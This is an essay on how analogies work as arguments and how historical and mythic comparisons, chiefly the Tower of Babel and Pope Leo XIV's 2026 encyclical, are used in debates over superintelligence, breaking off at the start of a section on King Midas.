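# Historical and mythic analogies in the debate over superintelligence

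## How an analogy works as an argument

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has one to study, so people who argue about it compare it to things they already know. Some use myths and legends, such as the Tower of Babel, King Midas and the golem, a clay servant that comes to life in Jewish legend. Others use the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the nuclear arms race that followed, or the long line of instruments that have extended human thought. These comparisons lead to very different advice. Someone thinking of the Manhattan Project may ask for a crash programme, while someone thinking of the golem may ask for an off switch.

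A nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. As of December 2026, the leading AI models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. Methods for monitoring such systems and keeping them to their makers' intentions remain imperfect. No society has a record of living alongside minds better than its own, so people turn to comparisons.

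### The form of the argument

An analogy sets a familiar thing, the source, beside a less familiar one, the target, and pairs off their parts. The list of pairs is the mapping. An argument by analogy goes one step beyond the list:

1. The source has features A, B and C, and it also has Q.
2. The target has counterparts of A, B and C.
3. So, plausibly, the target has Q as well, or something like it.

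The third line does not follow with certainty, and "plausibly" has two meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes. It can mean that the likeness raises the probability of Q by some amount, or only that Q has passed a first screening and deserves investigation. In 1934, for example, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that it might also kill pain. The guess was reason enough to run trials, without anyone estimating its probability, and trials on animals and then people confirmed it. When no trial is possible yet, as with superintelligence, it is easy to confuse the two meanings and treat an idea that deserves investigation as one that is likely.

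Counting the properties two things share is not a reliable way to judge the strength of an analogy between them. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, thought that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, the chance that they share any further property is 0.9. But there is no agreed way to count properties, and the person making the argument chooses which ones to mention. An advocate lists likenesses and a critic lists differences, so neither list is a fair sample.

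Some similarities also give no support to an analogy's conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, shares logical properties with "is congruent with", among line segments. Both relations are reflexive (each thing has the relation to itself), symmetric (if A has it to B, B has it to A) and transitive (if A has it to B and B has it to C, A has it to C). Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this similarity that congruent line segments do too.

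### The link between the likeness and the conclusion

The swan example has no connection between the shared features and the conclusion. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, built her 1966 account of analogy around that connection and set three conditions. First, the source and target must share some features that people can observe without a theory. Second, those features must have a causal relation to Q in the source, and there must be no compelling reason to deny the same sort of relation in the target. Third, nobody must have shown that the target lacks something essential to the source. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, with great success, but later found that heat is not conserved. Conservation is central to how fluids flow, so the analogy became unacceptable under Hesse's third condition.

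Hesse's rules, which require a causal link between the shared properties and the inferred one, are probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. The laboratory fluid was also attracted to points. Franklin knew of no cause that connected the twelve properties to this one, but he was right to think it worth testing whether lightning was attracted to points too. Mathematics is an even harder case for Hesse, because it has many good analogies but no causes.

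Paul Bartha's 2010 version loosens Hesse's idea into two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear causal, logical or statistical connection in the source from the shared features to Q. The second, potential for generalization, requires reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which means there is no known disanalogy (a difference between source and target that weakens the conclusion) at a critical point.

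Bartha's geometrical example shows what "critical" means here. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. One might guess by analogy that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but the only differences that matter are those that would stop the proof about rectangles from carrying over to boxes. A critic should therefore start from that proof and ask which of its assumptions fail in three dimensions. Arguments about AI rarely have a proof to start from, but a critic should still first explain why Q happened in the source and then check whether the same explanation applies to the target.

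John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can tell good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each good analogy rests on particular facts about the target. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, as happens when the sun catches mountain tops on earth, and concluded that the moon has mountains. He could do so because shadows form in the same way in both places. This view challenges anyone who argues by analogy, because if we already know that the connection holds in the target, the source seems unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that in many interesting cases we do not know this, and Norton's approach then gives us no useful way to tell better analogies from worse. In most comparisons used for superintelligence, we do not know whether the connection holds.

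### Reid's planets

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave the textbook example of an argument from analogy in 1785. Like the earth, Saturn, Jupiter, Mars, Venus and Mercury orbit the sun and get their light from it. Several turn on their axes and so have day and night, some have moons, and all obey the law of gravitation. Reid concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that they too are home to living creatures.

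Reid's argument looks respectable if we count likenesses, but it weakens under Bartha's first condition. Sunlight supports life on earth by feeding plants and keeping water from freezing, gravity holds the air in place, and rotation spreads the warmth around. A moon contributes little that life obviously needs. Even together, these features are not enough, because life as we know it also depends on liquid water and a tolerable temperature, and Reid's list mentions neither. For most of the planets, the argument then fails the second condition because of features the list leaves out: Venus has a surface hot enough to melt lead, and Jupiter and Saturn have no solid surface at all.

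Reid could not have known this, and that was roughly Mill's complaint. Mill thought people knew so little about the planets that a few similarities counted for almost nothing. The philosopher Susan Stebbing, writing in 1933, was kinder and found the argument "suggestive" because Reid had claimed so little. The two verdicts answer different questions, since Stebbing was judging whether the idea was worth investigating and Mill was judging whether anyone could say how likely it was to be true.

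Reid himself was wary of the method, warning that people naturally see more likeness between things than there is. His example was the ancient anatomists, who seldom dissected human bodies and made many mistakes about them because they worked from animals instead.

### Shared relations and shared surfaces

The psychologist Dedre Gentner, who has studied analogy since the 1980s, defines an analogy in *Analogy* (2025) as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. For example, the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant resistance (Δv = iR), just as the pressure difference along a water pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant (Δp = V̇k). By the same reasoning, a golem made of clay and a computer chip made of silicon would be analogous if both carried out an order to the letter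 when the person who gave it meant something else.

Unfortunately, people are less likely to recall an analogy that shares only underlying relations with the situation at hand. In a 2015 experiment that Gentner describes, Trench and Minervino asked people to argue persuasively about a situation using an analogy. Each situation had the same underlying structure as a popular film the participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants recalled the film and used it, compared with 30% when it did not.

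An analogy may therefore come to mind first because of surface likeness. A secret desert laboratory full of physicists looks like a guarded campus full of programmers, whether or not the same causes are at work in both. Gentner adds, however, that in ordinary life surface likeness often comes with a deeper likeness, and that experts get better at recalling cases by their structure alone.

A rich match of relations doesn't guarantee a true conclusion, and a closer match doesn't always make a stronger argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and in 1993 the scientist Christopher McKay suggested by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like Mars today than Mars 3.5 billion years ago, which was warmer. But the analogy supports life on ancient Mars more strongly, because the cold that makes present-day Mars a closer match also makes life less likely. Gentner's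 theory explains well which analogies people find satisfying, but judging whether an analogy is right requires asking how each shared feature affects the likelihood of the conclusion.

### What a historical case can give, and what a myth can give

A historical event is useful as the source of an analogy because it proves that such a thing is possible, and the documents may show how it came about. But it cannot be repeated. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright allows that a single careful experiment can support a general conclusion if the experimenter controls the materials and knows the background well, but nobody has that kind of control over the events of 1914 or 1945.

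The political scientist Alexander George studied this difficulty for three decades. *Knowledge for Statecraft* (George, 1999) observes that experts often disagree about the lesson of an event, and that when they do agree, statesmen often apply the lesson to a new situation that differs in important ways. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2016) says more bluntly that the differences between two historical situations nearly always outnumber the similarities. George's remedy was to compare many cases of one recurring problem, such as deterrence (preventing an action by credibly threatening to punish it or make it futile), and work out when a strategy tends to succeed or fail. There are no past cases of superintelligence to compare, but there are past cases of arms races, secret weapons programmes and treaties. A historical argument about one of these narrower matters therefore has more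 evidence to draw on than an argument about the arrival of superintelligence as a whole.

The American swine flu scare of 1976 shows how badly a short run of cases can mislead. That winter, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. According to a theory at the time, flu pandemics arrived every ten or eleven years, and the outbreaks of 1947, 1957 and 1968 seemed to fit. The theory helped shape the official assessment of the risk, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006), and later data proved it untenable. President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole country. The virus never became a killer, as History News Network recounts, and the vaccinations stopped after two months, following reports that 500 people had developed a paralysing nerve disease after the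 shot and more than 30 had died.

Some of the preparation is still defensible, because a small chance of another 1918 may justify considerable expense. That defence rests on the size of the possible loss and uses 1918 only as proof that such a pandemic can occur. It does not depend on the cycle or on a similar virus behaving in a similar way. Arguments about catastrophic risk from AI often have the same structure, and it helps to know whether a speaker is claiming that a catastrophe can occur or that events will follow an earlier pattern.

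A myth provides even less evidence. The storyteller decides how the story ends, so a hundred tales of wishes that go wrong show that people like such tales, but they are not evidence of how often wishes go wrong. A myth can still provide a concept, a value, or a pattern to look for. Philosophers call this the heuristic use of analogy, meaning its use as an aid to discovery. It matters because a person who has never thought about the gap between an order and its purpose may see it at once in a story.

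An analogy can also keep people looking for the wrong explanation. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and spent years searching the lines in the spectrum of light for the frequencies of a vibrating instrument. They could at least check the analogy against spectra, and quantum theory eventually explained the lines in an entirely different way.

### Listing likenesses and differences

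Historical cases can also serve as moral examples. The best-known instance comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy's advisers compared a proposed surprise air strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The comparison showed Kennedy what sort of act a surprise attack would be, without predicting anything about Soviet missiles. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato 2024) recounts that this helped persuade him against such an attack. His advisers also considered the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 but dropped both as less instructive.

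The Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May treated that episode as a model in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book about how officials use and misuse history. Most of their other cases went worse. In a passage that appears in Obsidian Rook's *ALLURING_ANALOGS* (2015), they sort analogies by allure and put the one that took hold in Washington in 1950 in the top class, "irresistible". When North Korea invaded the South, everyone saw the 1930s happening again and agreed that the lesson of the 1930s was to resist aggression.

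As a remedy, Neustadt and May recommended that before anyone discusses what to do, the staff write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear, and what they are presuming. When someone offers an analogy, the staff list the likenesses and differences between then and now. May's rule of thumb was that people who couldn't note at least three of each needed to talk further. They also recommended asking what new evidence would change a presumption, and having people state odds or bet on the outcome they expect.

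Spelling out an analogy exposes its hidden assumptions. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* gives the example of people who compare the war in Ukraine with the Munich crisis of 1938, when Germany threatened Czechoslovakia. Anyone who draws that analogy assumes that the differences between the two cases do not matter, including that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. That assumption may be defensible, but it is much harder to defend when someone has to state it outright.

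There is little evidence that the practice improves decisions. The main example is a single crisis that took place a quarter of a century before the method was developed, and Donato himself calls it simplistic to credit good history with the peaceful outcome. The lists also do not show which differences matter. Deciding that requires Bartha's question about the connection. The two work well together because making the list turns up differences that an advocate would have left out, and the question can then be used to decide which of them matter.

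### Fifty-five comparisons for AI

In the Institute for Law & AI's 2023 literature review *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI from expert, official and public debate and sorted them into five themes.

| Theme | What the comparison describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Brain, alien, black box, god or demon |
| Operation | How AI works | Evolutionary process, agent, "stochastic parrot" |
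| Relation | How people stand towards AI | Tool, animal, slave, "mind children" |
| Function | How people use AI | Electricity, nuclear weapons, judge, companion |
| Impact | Its risks and side effects | Pollutant, revolutionary technology |

Most entries in the table are labels of one or two words, without a plot. The table includes nuclear weapons but not the Tower of Babel or the golem. The golem does appear in *Metaphors for AI*, Making Science Public's overview of later studies, at the far end of a scale of human likeness that begins with the calculator.

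Maas treats these labels mainly as frames, ways of describing an issue that highlight some features and remedies and hide others. He finds that they influence policy at five stages. The first is invention. The phrase "computer on wheels" arguably helped keep engineers interested in electric cars after General Motors cancelled its EV1. In the Soviet Union of the 1950s, ideologues rejected the comparison between man and machine, and researchers came to treat computers as "tools to think with" instead of thinking machines. The second stage is research, where a comparison between software code and legal text led lawyers to study code.

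Frames affect which problems reach the political agenda. Campaigners won bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines partly by emphasizing the injuries they cause, but have had less success with "killer robots". Once a problem is on the agenda, the frame also affects which remedies look natural. If people see AI as a product, product-safety law seems to cover it. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, summarizing Maas's argument, explains that this view can divert attention from risks that arise while a company is still developing a system.

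The last stage is legislation and the courts. In American law, Section 230 protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may enjoy some of that protection if judges liken the chatbot to a search engine, but may be liable for what it produces if they see it as providing content of its own.

These histories show that certain frames and policies occurred together, but it is harder to show that different frames would have led to different policies. Maas attributes the creation of US Cyber Command in part to the military's habit of calling the internet a "space", a domain of conflict like land or sea, but the armed forces had other reasons to want such a command. Experiments that vary only the metaphor can isolate its effect.

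Maas also writes that a metaphor cannot, in some sense, be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right when a metaphor is used only to frame an issue, but it is too generous when someone draws a factual conclusion from the metaphor. The conclusion can be false, and the connection behind it can be missing, even if the metaphor was useful for getting people's attention.

A reader who meets one of these comparisons in an argument about superintelligence can therefore ask who is using it and why. The reader can then check which parts of the old story or event correspond to which parts of the new situation, and whether they work the same way or only look alike. The conclusion also needs to be stated plainly, because a forecast, a policy and a moral warning require different support. Finally, the reader can ask what would defeat the argument. Differences are always easy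 to find, but the ones that matter are those that weaken the link between the likeness and the conclusion. Venus's heat defeats Reid's argument, for example, while its lack of a moon does little harm.

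## The Tower of Babel

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV opened a long letter on artificial intelligence with the Tower of Babel, and within weeks biblical scholars, lawyers and policy researchers were disputing his reading of the story. Other writers had already applied it to AI, including superintelligence, but disagreed about what the tower stood for. Much of the disagreement comes from the story itself, which takes up only nine verses of Genesis and lacks some of the details people remember.

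### Genesis 11:1–9

At the start the whole earth has one language. People migrating from the east settle on a plain in the land of Shinar, in Mesopotamia. They agree to make hard-burned bricks, which they use instead of stone, with bitumen for mortar. Then they propose building a city and a tower "with its top in the heavens". In the translation in Biblia's *Genesis 11:1–9*, they want to make a name for themselves and fear that otherwise they will be "scattered abroad upon the face of the whole earth".

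God comes down to look at the tower. He remarks that the builders are one people with one language, that this is only the beginning of what they will do, and that "nothing that they propose to do will now be impossible for them". So he confuses their language so that they cannot understand one another, and scatters them across the earth, and they stop building. The name Babel puns on the Hebrew verb *balal*, "to confuse".

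In the nine verses of the Babel story, God's one comment on the builders concerns what they will be able to do. Nobody calls them proud or wicked, God does not knock the tower down, and nobody dies. Some translators have added wrongdoing to the story. Among the English versions of the sixth verse in Bible Gateway's *Genesis 11:6*, one adds that the builders will act "in rebellion against Me" and changes "nothing" to "no evil thing". The versions beside it have neither phrase.

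### What the builders did wrong

The most familiar reading is that the builders challenged heaven out of pride, and God punished them for it. This is also the oldest surviving explanation, found in the book of Jubilees, a Jewish retelling of Genesis from about 200 BC. Milton's *Paradise Lost* and Pieter Bruegel's painting of a vast unfinished tower later helped to popularize it.

John Walton, an Old Testament scholar who wrote his dissertation on the passage, came to think this reading fails. In Christianity Today's *Beware Our Tower of Babel*, he argues that people in the ancient Near East thought it honourable to make a name for oneself, usually through great deeds or by having children who would remember you. The builders also wanted to stay together, as most families do. Some interpreters accuse them of disobeying God's instruction in Genesis 1:28 to fill the earth, but Walton reads that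 verse as a blessing, which nobody can disobey.

Walton's main evidence is archaeological. Almost all interpreters now take the tower for a ziggurat, a temple tower that Mesopotamian cities built so that a god could come down, not so that people could climb up. Worshippers believed that gods needed food, clothing and housing, and that a god who received them would make the city prosper. On Walton's reading, the builders' fault, if they had one, was trying to put God in their debt. He doesn't mention AI, but his reading would give the analogy an unusual target, namely people who build something far more powerful than themselves and expect it to be useful to them in return.

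*The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw* (Polonetsky and Tene, 2026) collects several Jewish readings in which power matters more than pride. The medieval commentator Nachmanides thought that Babel reversed God's original blessing. God had blessed people to spread out and fill the earth, but the builders wanted one city and one name for everybody. Walton's point about Genesis 1:28 does not refute this reading, because people can turn away from a blessing without breaking any rule. Rabbi Jonathan Sacks read the story as the Bible's first critique of empire, meaning the attempt to impose a single order on people who differ.

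Sacks also thought that God had always intended there to be many nations and languages, so the scattering restored that plan. The biblical scholar Theodore Hiebert goes further and reads the story as an account of how the world came to have many cultures, with neither pride nor punishment in it. His reading fits the plot fairly well, since the story begins with one language and ends with many, but it doesn't easily explain why God sounds concerned about what the builders will do next.

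Rabbinic storytellers added scenes to the Genesis account. In *Pirkei d'Rabbi Eliezer*, the tower is so tall that a brick takes a year to reach the top. The builders keep working when a man falls to his death, but when a brick falls they sit down and weep, because it will take another year to replace. In another collection, *Genesis Rabbah*, a builder asks for an axe just as the languages change, his partner hands him a shovel, and the builder attacks him. Polonetsky and Tene see in that scene a system that has grown beyond what the people inside it can understand.

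### Uses of the story for advanced AI

In May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built with OpenAI to train very large AI models. Joanna Ng, a former head of research at IBM Canada, responded the next month in Christianity Today with *How Artificial Super-Intelligence Is Today's Tower of Babel* (2020). She criticized the "singleton", a single superintelligent decision-maker so powerful that nothing else could threaten it. Ng argued that building a singleton that would dominate mankind was a bid for supremacy, like building a tower to reach the heavens. In her view, both sets of builders sought their own glory instead of God's and trusted what they had made more than the God who made them.

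Ng doubted that anyone could build such a machine. She asked whether superintelligence might be "unattainable by nature", another human project bound to fail, and urged engineers to work on augmentation, meaning machines that extend human thinking instead of replacing it. Genesis is a strange text to cite for her doubt, because in it God intervenes on the grounds that nothing will be beyond the builders.

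Ng's argument depends on premises from elsewhere in the Bible. She writes that people bear the image of God and have a spirit that no machine can reach. This belief already gives readers a reason to doubt that machines could surpass people in every respect, and the story of Babel will not persuade anyone who rejects it. Her technical evidence is also out of date, because she described the AI of her day as able to solve only narrow problems, and the leading models no longer fit that description. The singleton comparison has held up better because Genesis plainly describes everyone gathered into one project.

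In *Babel and Beyond*, an essay on whether humanity can unite, Mark Gubrud uses "Babel problem" to mean humanity's inability to communicate and act together even when it has the technology to do so. Gubrud, the physicist who coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, feared that if people did not solve this problem, advanced AI would only divide them faster. One reader, Margarita Iudin, commented that she did not understand why he had chosen Babel, since it "symbolizes lots of the things at once".

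David Dumaresq, a writer and software developer, applies Gubrud's phrase to the present in AI and Faith's *The Man Who Invented AGI and the Tower We're Still Building*. He describes one camp that talks about speed and abundance and another that talks about caution, with no shared moral vocabulary for settling their disagreement. Companies and countries race because each fears that a rival will finish first. Dumaresq does not think engineers can fix this, because getting a model to do its task doesn't settle whose values it should serve, and a divided humanity will build its divisions into its machines. He hopes for a unity that people receive from above instead of constructing, a remedy he takes from the Bahá'í faith. That faith began in nineteenth-century Persia with a merchant who called himself the Báb, or Gate. Babylon's name also referred to a gate, meaning "Gate of the Gods" in Akkadian,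 the city's ancient language.

He and Gubrud describe a real difficulty, but the story in Genesis is the reverse. There the builders are dangerous because they understand each other perfectly, and the work ends as soon as they cannot. In Dumaresq's version, people already misunderstand each other and the tower still goes up. If confusion among AI developers had the effect it has in Genesis, anyone afraid of superintelligence should welcome it. It does not have that effect, because each company can build its own system without agreeing with the others about anything. The analogy and the story share only the word "Babel" and the general idea of people misunderstanding each other.

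### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, a formal letter setting out the Church's teaching, in Rome on 25 May 2026, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026). In the introduction to *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), Leo describes a choice between constructing a new Tower of Babel and building "the city in which God and humanity dwell together". The city is Jerusalem, whose walls Nehemiah rebuilt after the Babylonians had destroyed them.

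Leo's reading of Babel combines several older ones. In a passage quoted in Del Brocco's *In ‘Magnifica Humanitas,’ Pope Leo proposes synodality to the whole world* (2026), he writes that Babel "reveals the limits of any effort that, however grandiose, arises from self-affirmation", which is the traditional charge of pride. Such an effort also "sacrifices human dignity for efficiency", which is close to the rabbis' complaint about the brick. Del Brocco adds concentration of power to these criticisms. Leo's most distinctive claim is that no single language, "even a digital one", could capture everything about a human being as data and measured output.

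Fleur Dorrell's *A Biblical Response to Magnifica Humanitas*, written for the Catholic bishops of England and Wales, gives the history behind the other half of the comparison, Nehemiah's rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls. Nehemiah was cupbearer to the Persian emperor Artaxerxes, a post of authority at court. Persia faced revolts in Egypt, and the emperor wanted a loyal, settled Judah as a buffer. Jerusalem was then little more than a country town. Nehemiah prayed and fasted, travelled there with the emperor's commission, and inspected the boundaries by night with a few assistants. He then gathered the leading families and invited each to join the work. They finished the walls in 52 days, despite opposition from neighbouring leaders. He also confronted the nobles who were charging interest to their own people and selling them into slavery for debt.

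Leo emphasizes Nehemiah's method. Nehemiah "did not impose solutions from above", Leo writes, but gave each family a section of the wall, listened to their worries and coordinated their efforts. Leo credits the city's revival to "the shared responsibility of all", including priests, artisans, women and young people.

People build in both stories, so Leo's comparison gives no grounds for rejecting technology. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department for social questions, summarizes the choice as either letting technology and progress guide civilization by themselves or putting the dignity of the person first and using technical progress as an instrument. Leo is more hopeful in a message reported by the Order of the Holy Sepulchre, a Catholic order of knights. He calls AI a possible "construction site of history", says that disarming it is not enough because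 "we must also build", and tells his readers not to fear it.

Pope Leo's comparison to Babel does not depend on how intelligent machines become. He is warning about a way of building, and his warning would apply to software that sorts job applications as much as to a superintelligence. He does not use the comparison to predict that machines will overtake people or to argue that they cannot. Nathan Schneider (2026), in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, thinks a central thread of the encyclical is an answer to the "secular apocalypses" that have spread in AI culture. If Schneider is right, quoting Leo's tower as a prophecy of such an apocalypse would badly misread the encyclical.

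People who work on AI had mixed reactions. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agreed with Leo that people in Amodei's position should not decide the future of the technology on their own. Others in Silicon Valley replied that the Church is not competent to discuss AI. Jeremy Nixon, a well-connected figure in the Bay Area's AI scene, told an interviewer that the Church could not have a position because "they don't understand it", according to Baptist News Global. That outlet's own columnist, a preacher, approved of the two biblical images.

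The economist Benito Arruñada made a more useful complaint in The Objective's *Babel Without Jerusalem* (2026). He thinks the choice itself is sound, but that Leo spends almost the whole letter warning against Babel and says very little about how to rebuild Jerusalem. That is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to take policy from the comparison. Building like Nehemiah means consulting people and sharing out the work, which is decent advice, but a legislator who follows it still has to decide which AI systems to permit.

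### Objections to Leo's reading

In the Catholic magazine America, Cathleen Chopra-McGowan, who teaches the Hebrew Bible at Santa Clara University, objected to both halves of the comparison. She accepts that an encyclical, like a sermon, may pick out the themes it needs, but she questions whether Leo picked the right ones. He treats Babel as a story about people who forget where their power comes from. She answers that the builders in Genesis are right to think they are powerful, and that God says they are.

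She places Babel in a series of episodes about powers that God does not want human beings to have. Earlier in Genesis, he keeps immortality from Adam and Eve, and at Babel he takes away a shared language. She sees the danger in a world where all information passes through the same systems, because people there are easier to monitor, predict and control. She argues that Leo misses this by stressing broken communication, although she grants that his line about a single digital language comes close.

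Chopra-McGowan's case against Nehemiah is harsher. In the last chapter of his book he boasts of how he treated men who had married foreign women: "I beat some of them and pulled out their hair." He managed imperial resources, organized labour and enforced compliance. Walls also keep people out, and she thinks it unwise to offer one as a model when so many politicians are promising to build them.

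One could defend Leo by noting that he cites only chapters 2 to 6, which cover the building of the wall, while the beatings come in chapter 13. An analogy may use part of a story if that part doesn't depend on what is left out, and Nehemiah's attacks on mixed marriages did not get the wall built. His commission from Artaxerxes is harder to leave out, because it gave him the standing to summon the families, and without it the "shared responsibility" might never have started. Dorrell, who is sympathetic to Leo, concedes both the exclusion and the centralized control, and compares the control with the dangers of a single system such as the internet or AI.

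Looking only at who gave the orders, Babel seems the more cooperative project and Jerusalem the more centrally commanded one. Genesis mentions no king at Babel, and the builders say "Come, let us" to one another and appear to agree. In Jerusalem, a governor backed by an emperor directed the work. Leo's contrast still holds for the builders' aims, making a name for themselves or repairing a ruined town, and for how they worked, uniformly or divided by family. It is much weaker as a contrast between central command and free cooperation.

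The privacy specialists Polonetsky and Tene accept Leo's choice of story but think the rabbis found more in it than a warning against pride. In the rabbis' legend, a brick mattered more than a man. Polonetsky and Tene apply this to firms that automate the work of translators, illustrators and junior office staff and treat the people as costs to remove. They also apply it to weapons that choose their own targets. Here the legend serves as a moral example, much as Pearl Harbor did for Kennedy's advisers in 1962. It illustrates a kind of wrong but is not evidence that a given company is committing it.

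They point out that two governments, about six companies and a handful of individuals hold most of the computing capacity, money and talent for advanced AI. They also cite a rule from the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate. If all the judges of ancient Israel's high court voted to convict in a capital case, the defendant went free, because a court without a dissenter was presumed to have stopped thinking.

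Polonetsky and Tene's last application of the Babel story comes nearest to superintelligence. AI systems more capable than people might design markets and institutions that work well but that no human can understand. "You cannot explain the bond market to an ant", they write, and people may become the ants. The worry deserves attention, but Babel gives it little support. The work at Babel stops because people no longer understand one another, whereas in their imagined future people still do, and the machines' work continues without them. They partly concede the difference when they call this confusion a side effect of ambition rather than a curse from above.

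In *What the Pope's Encyclical Misses About Language* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Michael Rosen argues that Pope Leo has misjudged what AI does to language. He calls large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "the anti-Babel" because they translate in real time, transcribe speech, and let people give a computer instructions in ordinary words. A speaker of a small language can therefore reach the rest of the world without giving up that language. Rosen admits that chatbots tend to write alike and that modern technology in general threatens some endangered languages, but he thinks the gain is much larger.

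Rosen has a good point about translation, and Leo's line does not really deny it. Leo objects to the belief that data can capture a whole person, and someone could hold that belief in any number of languages. Chopra-McGowan's reading is more awkward for Rosen. If everyone on earth can talk to everyone else through a few companies' models, people will still speak many languages but will rely on one underlying system. Good translation also undoes the confusion of tongues, returning humanity to the condition that troubled God in the sixth verse. Whether one welcomes that depends on what one expects people to do with the power.

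### What carries over to superintelligence

The argument that superintelligence will end badly because the tower did has trouble meeting Paul Bartha's first condition for a good analogy, which requires an explanation of how the shared features led to the outcome in the original case. The builders resemble today's AI companies in having a new technique, a large ambition and a wish for fame. But in Genesis the project ended because God stopped it, not because of these features themselves, and without his intervention the builders would presumably have carried on. A believer may expect God to intervene again, but that expectation rests on beliefs about God, and the resemblance between a tower and a data centre adds almost no support.

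Readers who don't believe that God will stop AI development need something else in the analogy that could, which might be a government, a financial crash or a technical obstacle. Each would stop development for a different reason and at a different time, and there is no basis in Genesis for choosing among them.

The builders also never finish the tower, so the story doesn't show what would have happened if they had. God treats their growing power as a reason to act, but he doesn't say what harm he is preventing. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone and someone who expects it to cure every disease can therefore both accept the story.

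The Tower of Babel has no goals of its own, and all the danger in the story comes from the people building it. Many people who worry about superintelligence, however, fear the machine itself, which might pursue ends its makers never intended. Legends in which the created thing acts, such as that of the golem, match this fear more closely.

The connection between unity and power in the sixth verse holds up better. The builders are one people with one language, so nothing they propose will be impossible for them. This has ordinary human causes and doesn't require God to intervene. People can do more when they can all coordinate, and when everyone belongs to the same project, nobody is left outside to resist it. The same could be true of a group that controlled the only superintelligence. Ng's singleton, Sacks's empire and Chopra-McGowan's single system all rely on this part of the story.

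The story of Babel fits the present less well than it fits a future some people fear. In Genesis, the builders work together on one tower, while the companies and governments now building advanced AI compete with one another. For the story to apply fully, one of them would have to win, or they would have to merge. Genesis can draw attention to that possibility, but judging how likely it is, and how badly the winner would behave, requires evidence about technology and about how people have used concentrated power before.

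### One set of rules or many

People who use the story disagree most sharply over whether the world should have a single regime for AI. If the problem is that people cannot act together, as Gubrud thinks, then the solution is a common agreement, and separate national rules are part of the problem. Polonetsky and Tene conclude nearly the opposite. They want law and democratic institutions to have the final say over AI, but they distrust any single global framework, which they expect would impose "one ethical vocabulary, drawn largely from Western values" on places such as India and Africa, whose needs and priorities differ from Silicon Valley's. They write that the differences between jurisdictions may be "our last safeguard" against one company or country defining the future for everyone else.

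Both positions have a basis in the text. Gubrud wants to escape the condition at the end of the story, where people cannot understand one another, while Polonetsky and Tene want to prevent the one at the beginning, where everyone speaks the same language. Quoting the story cannot settle which position is right, because God creates the confusion as a remedy for the common language.

A single world body that built and ran all advanced AI would look much like the tower. A treaty under which countries kept their own AI laws but all banned one especially dangerous kind of system would not, because the countries would remain as different as before in everything else. Polonetsky and Tene's argument is much stronger against the world body than against the treaty. Genesis is also hard to use as an argument against global authority as such, because God, who has authority over the whole earth, breaks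 up the builders' power.

Nehemiah's wall suggests an arrangement between the two, with each family responsible for its own section. But a gap in one section would have exposed the families who had finished theirs. How much that matters for AI depends on how far the harm spreads. If a country writes poor rules on automated hiring, its own citizens suffer most, and other countries can learn from the mistake. But if a country lets a company build a superintelligence that nobody can control, careful rules everywhere else will not protect anyone.

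## King Midas, the golem and the sorcerer's apprentice

In many old stories about wishes and magical servants, someone gets hold of a great power, gives it an order, and suffers when it obeys. The trouble has a different cause in each story, so each suggests a different precaution, though writers on AI often treat the stories as interchangeable.

### The original plots

Ovid tells the story of Midas in the eleventh book of the *Metamorphoses*, a Latin poem from about AD 8. King Midas looks after the drunken Silenus and returns him to the god Bacchus, who offers Midas any gift he likes. Midas asks that everything his body touches turn to gold. He tries it on a twig, a stone and an apple and is delighted, but then bread hardens in his hand and wine turns to liquid gold in his mouth. He begs for mercy, and Bacchus has him wash the power away in the river Pactolus. Midas's mistake is in how he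 words the wish, because he says "everything" without thinking about food.

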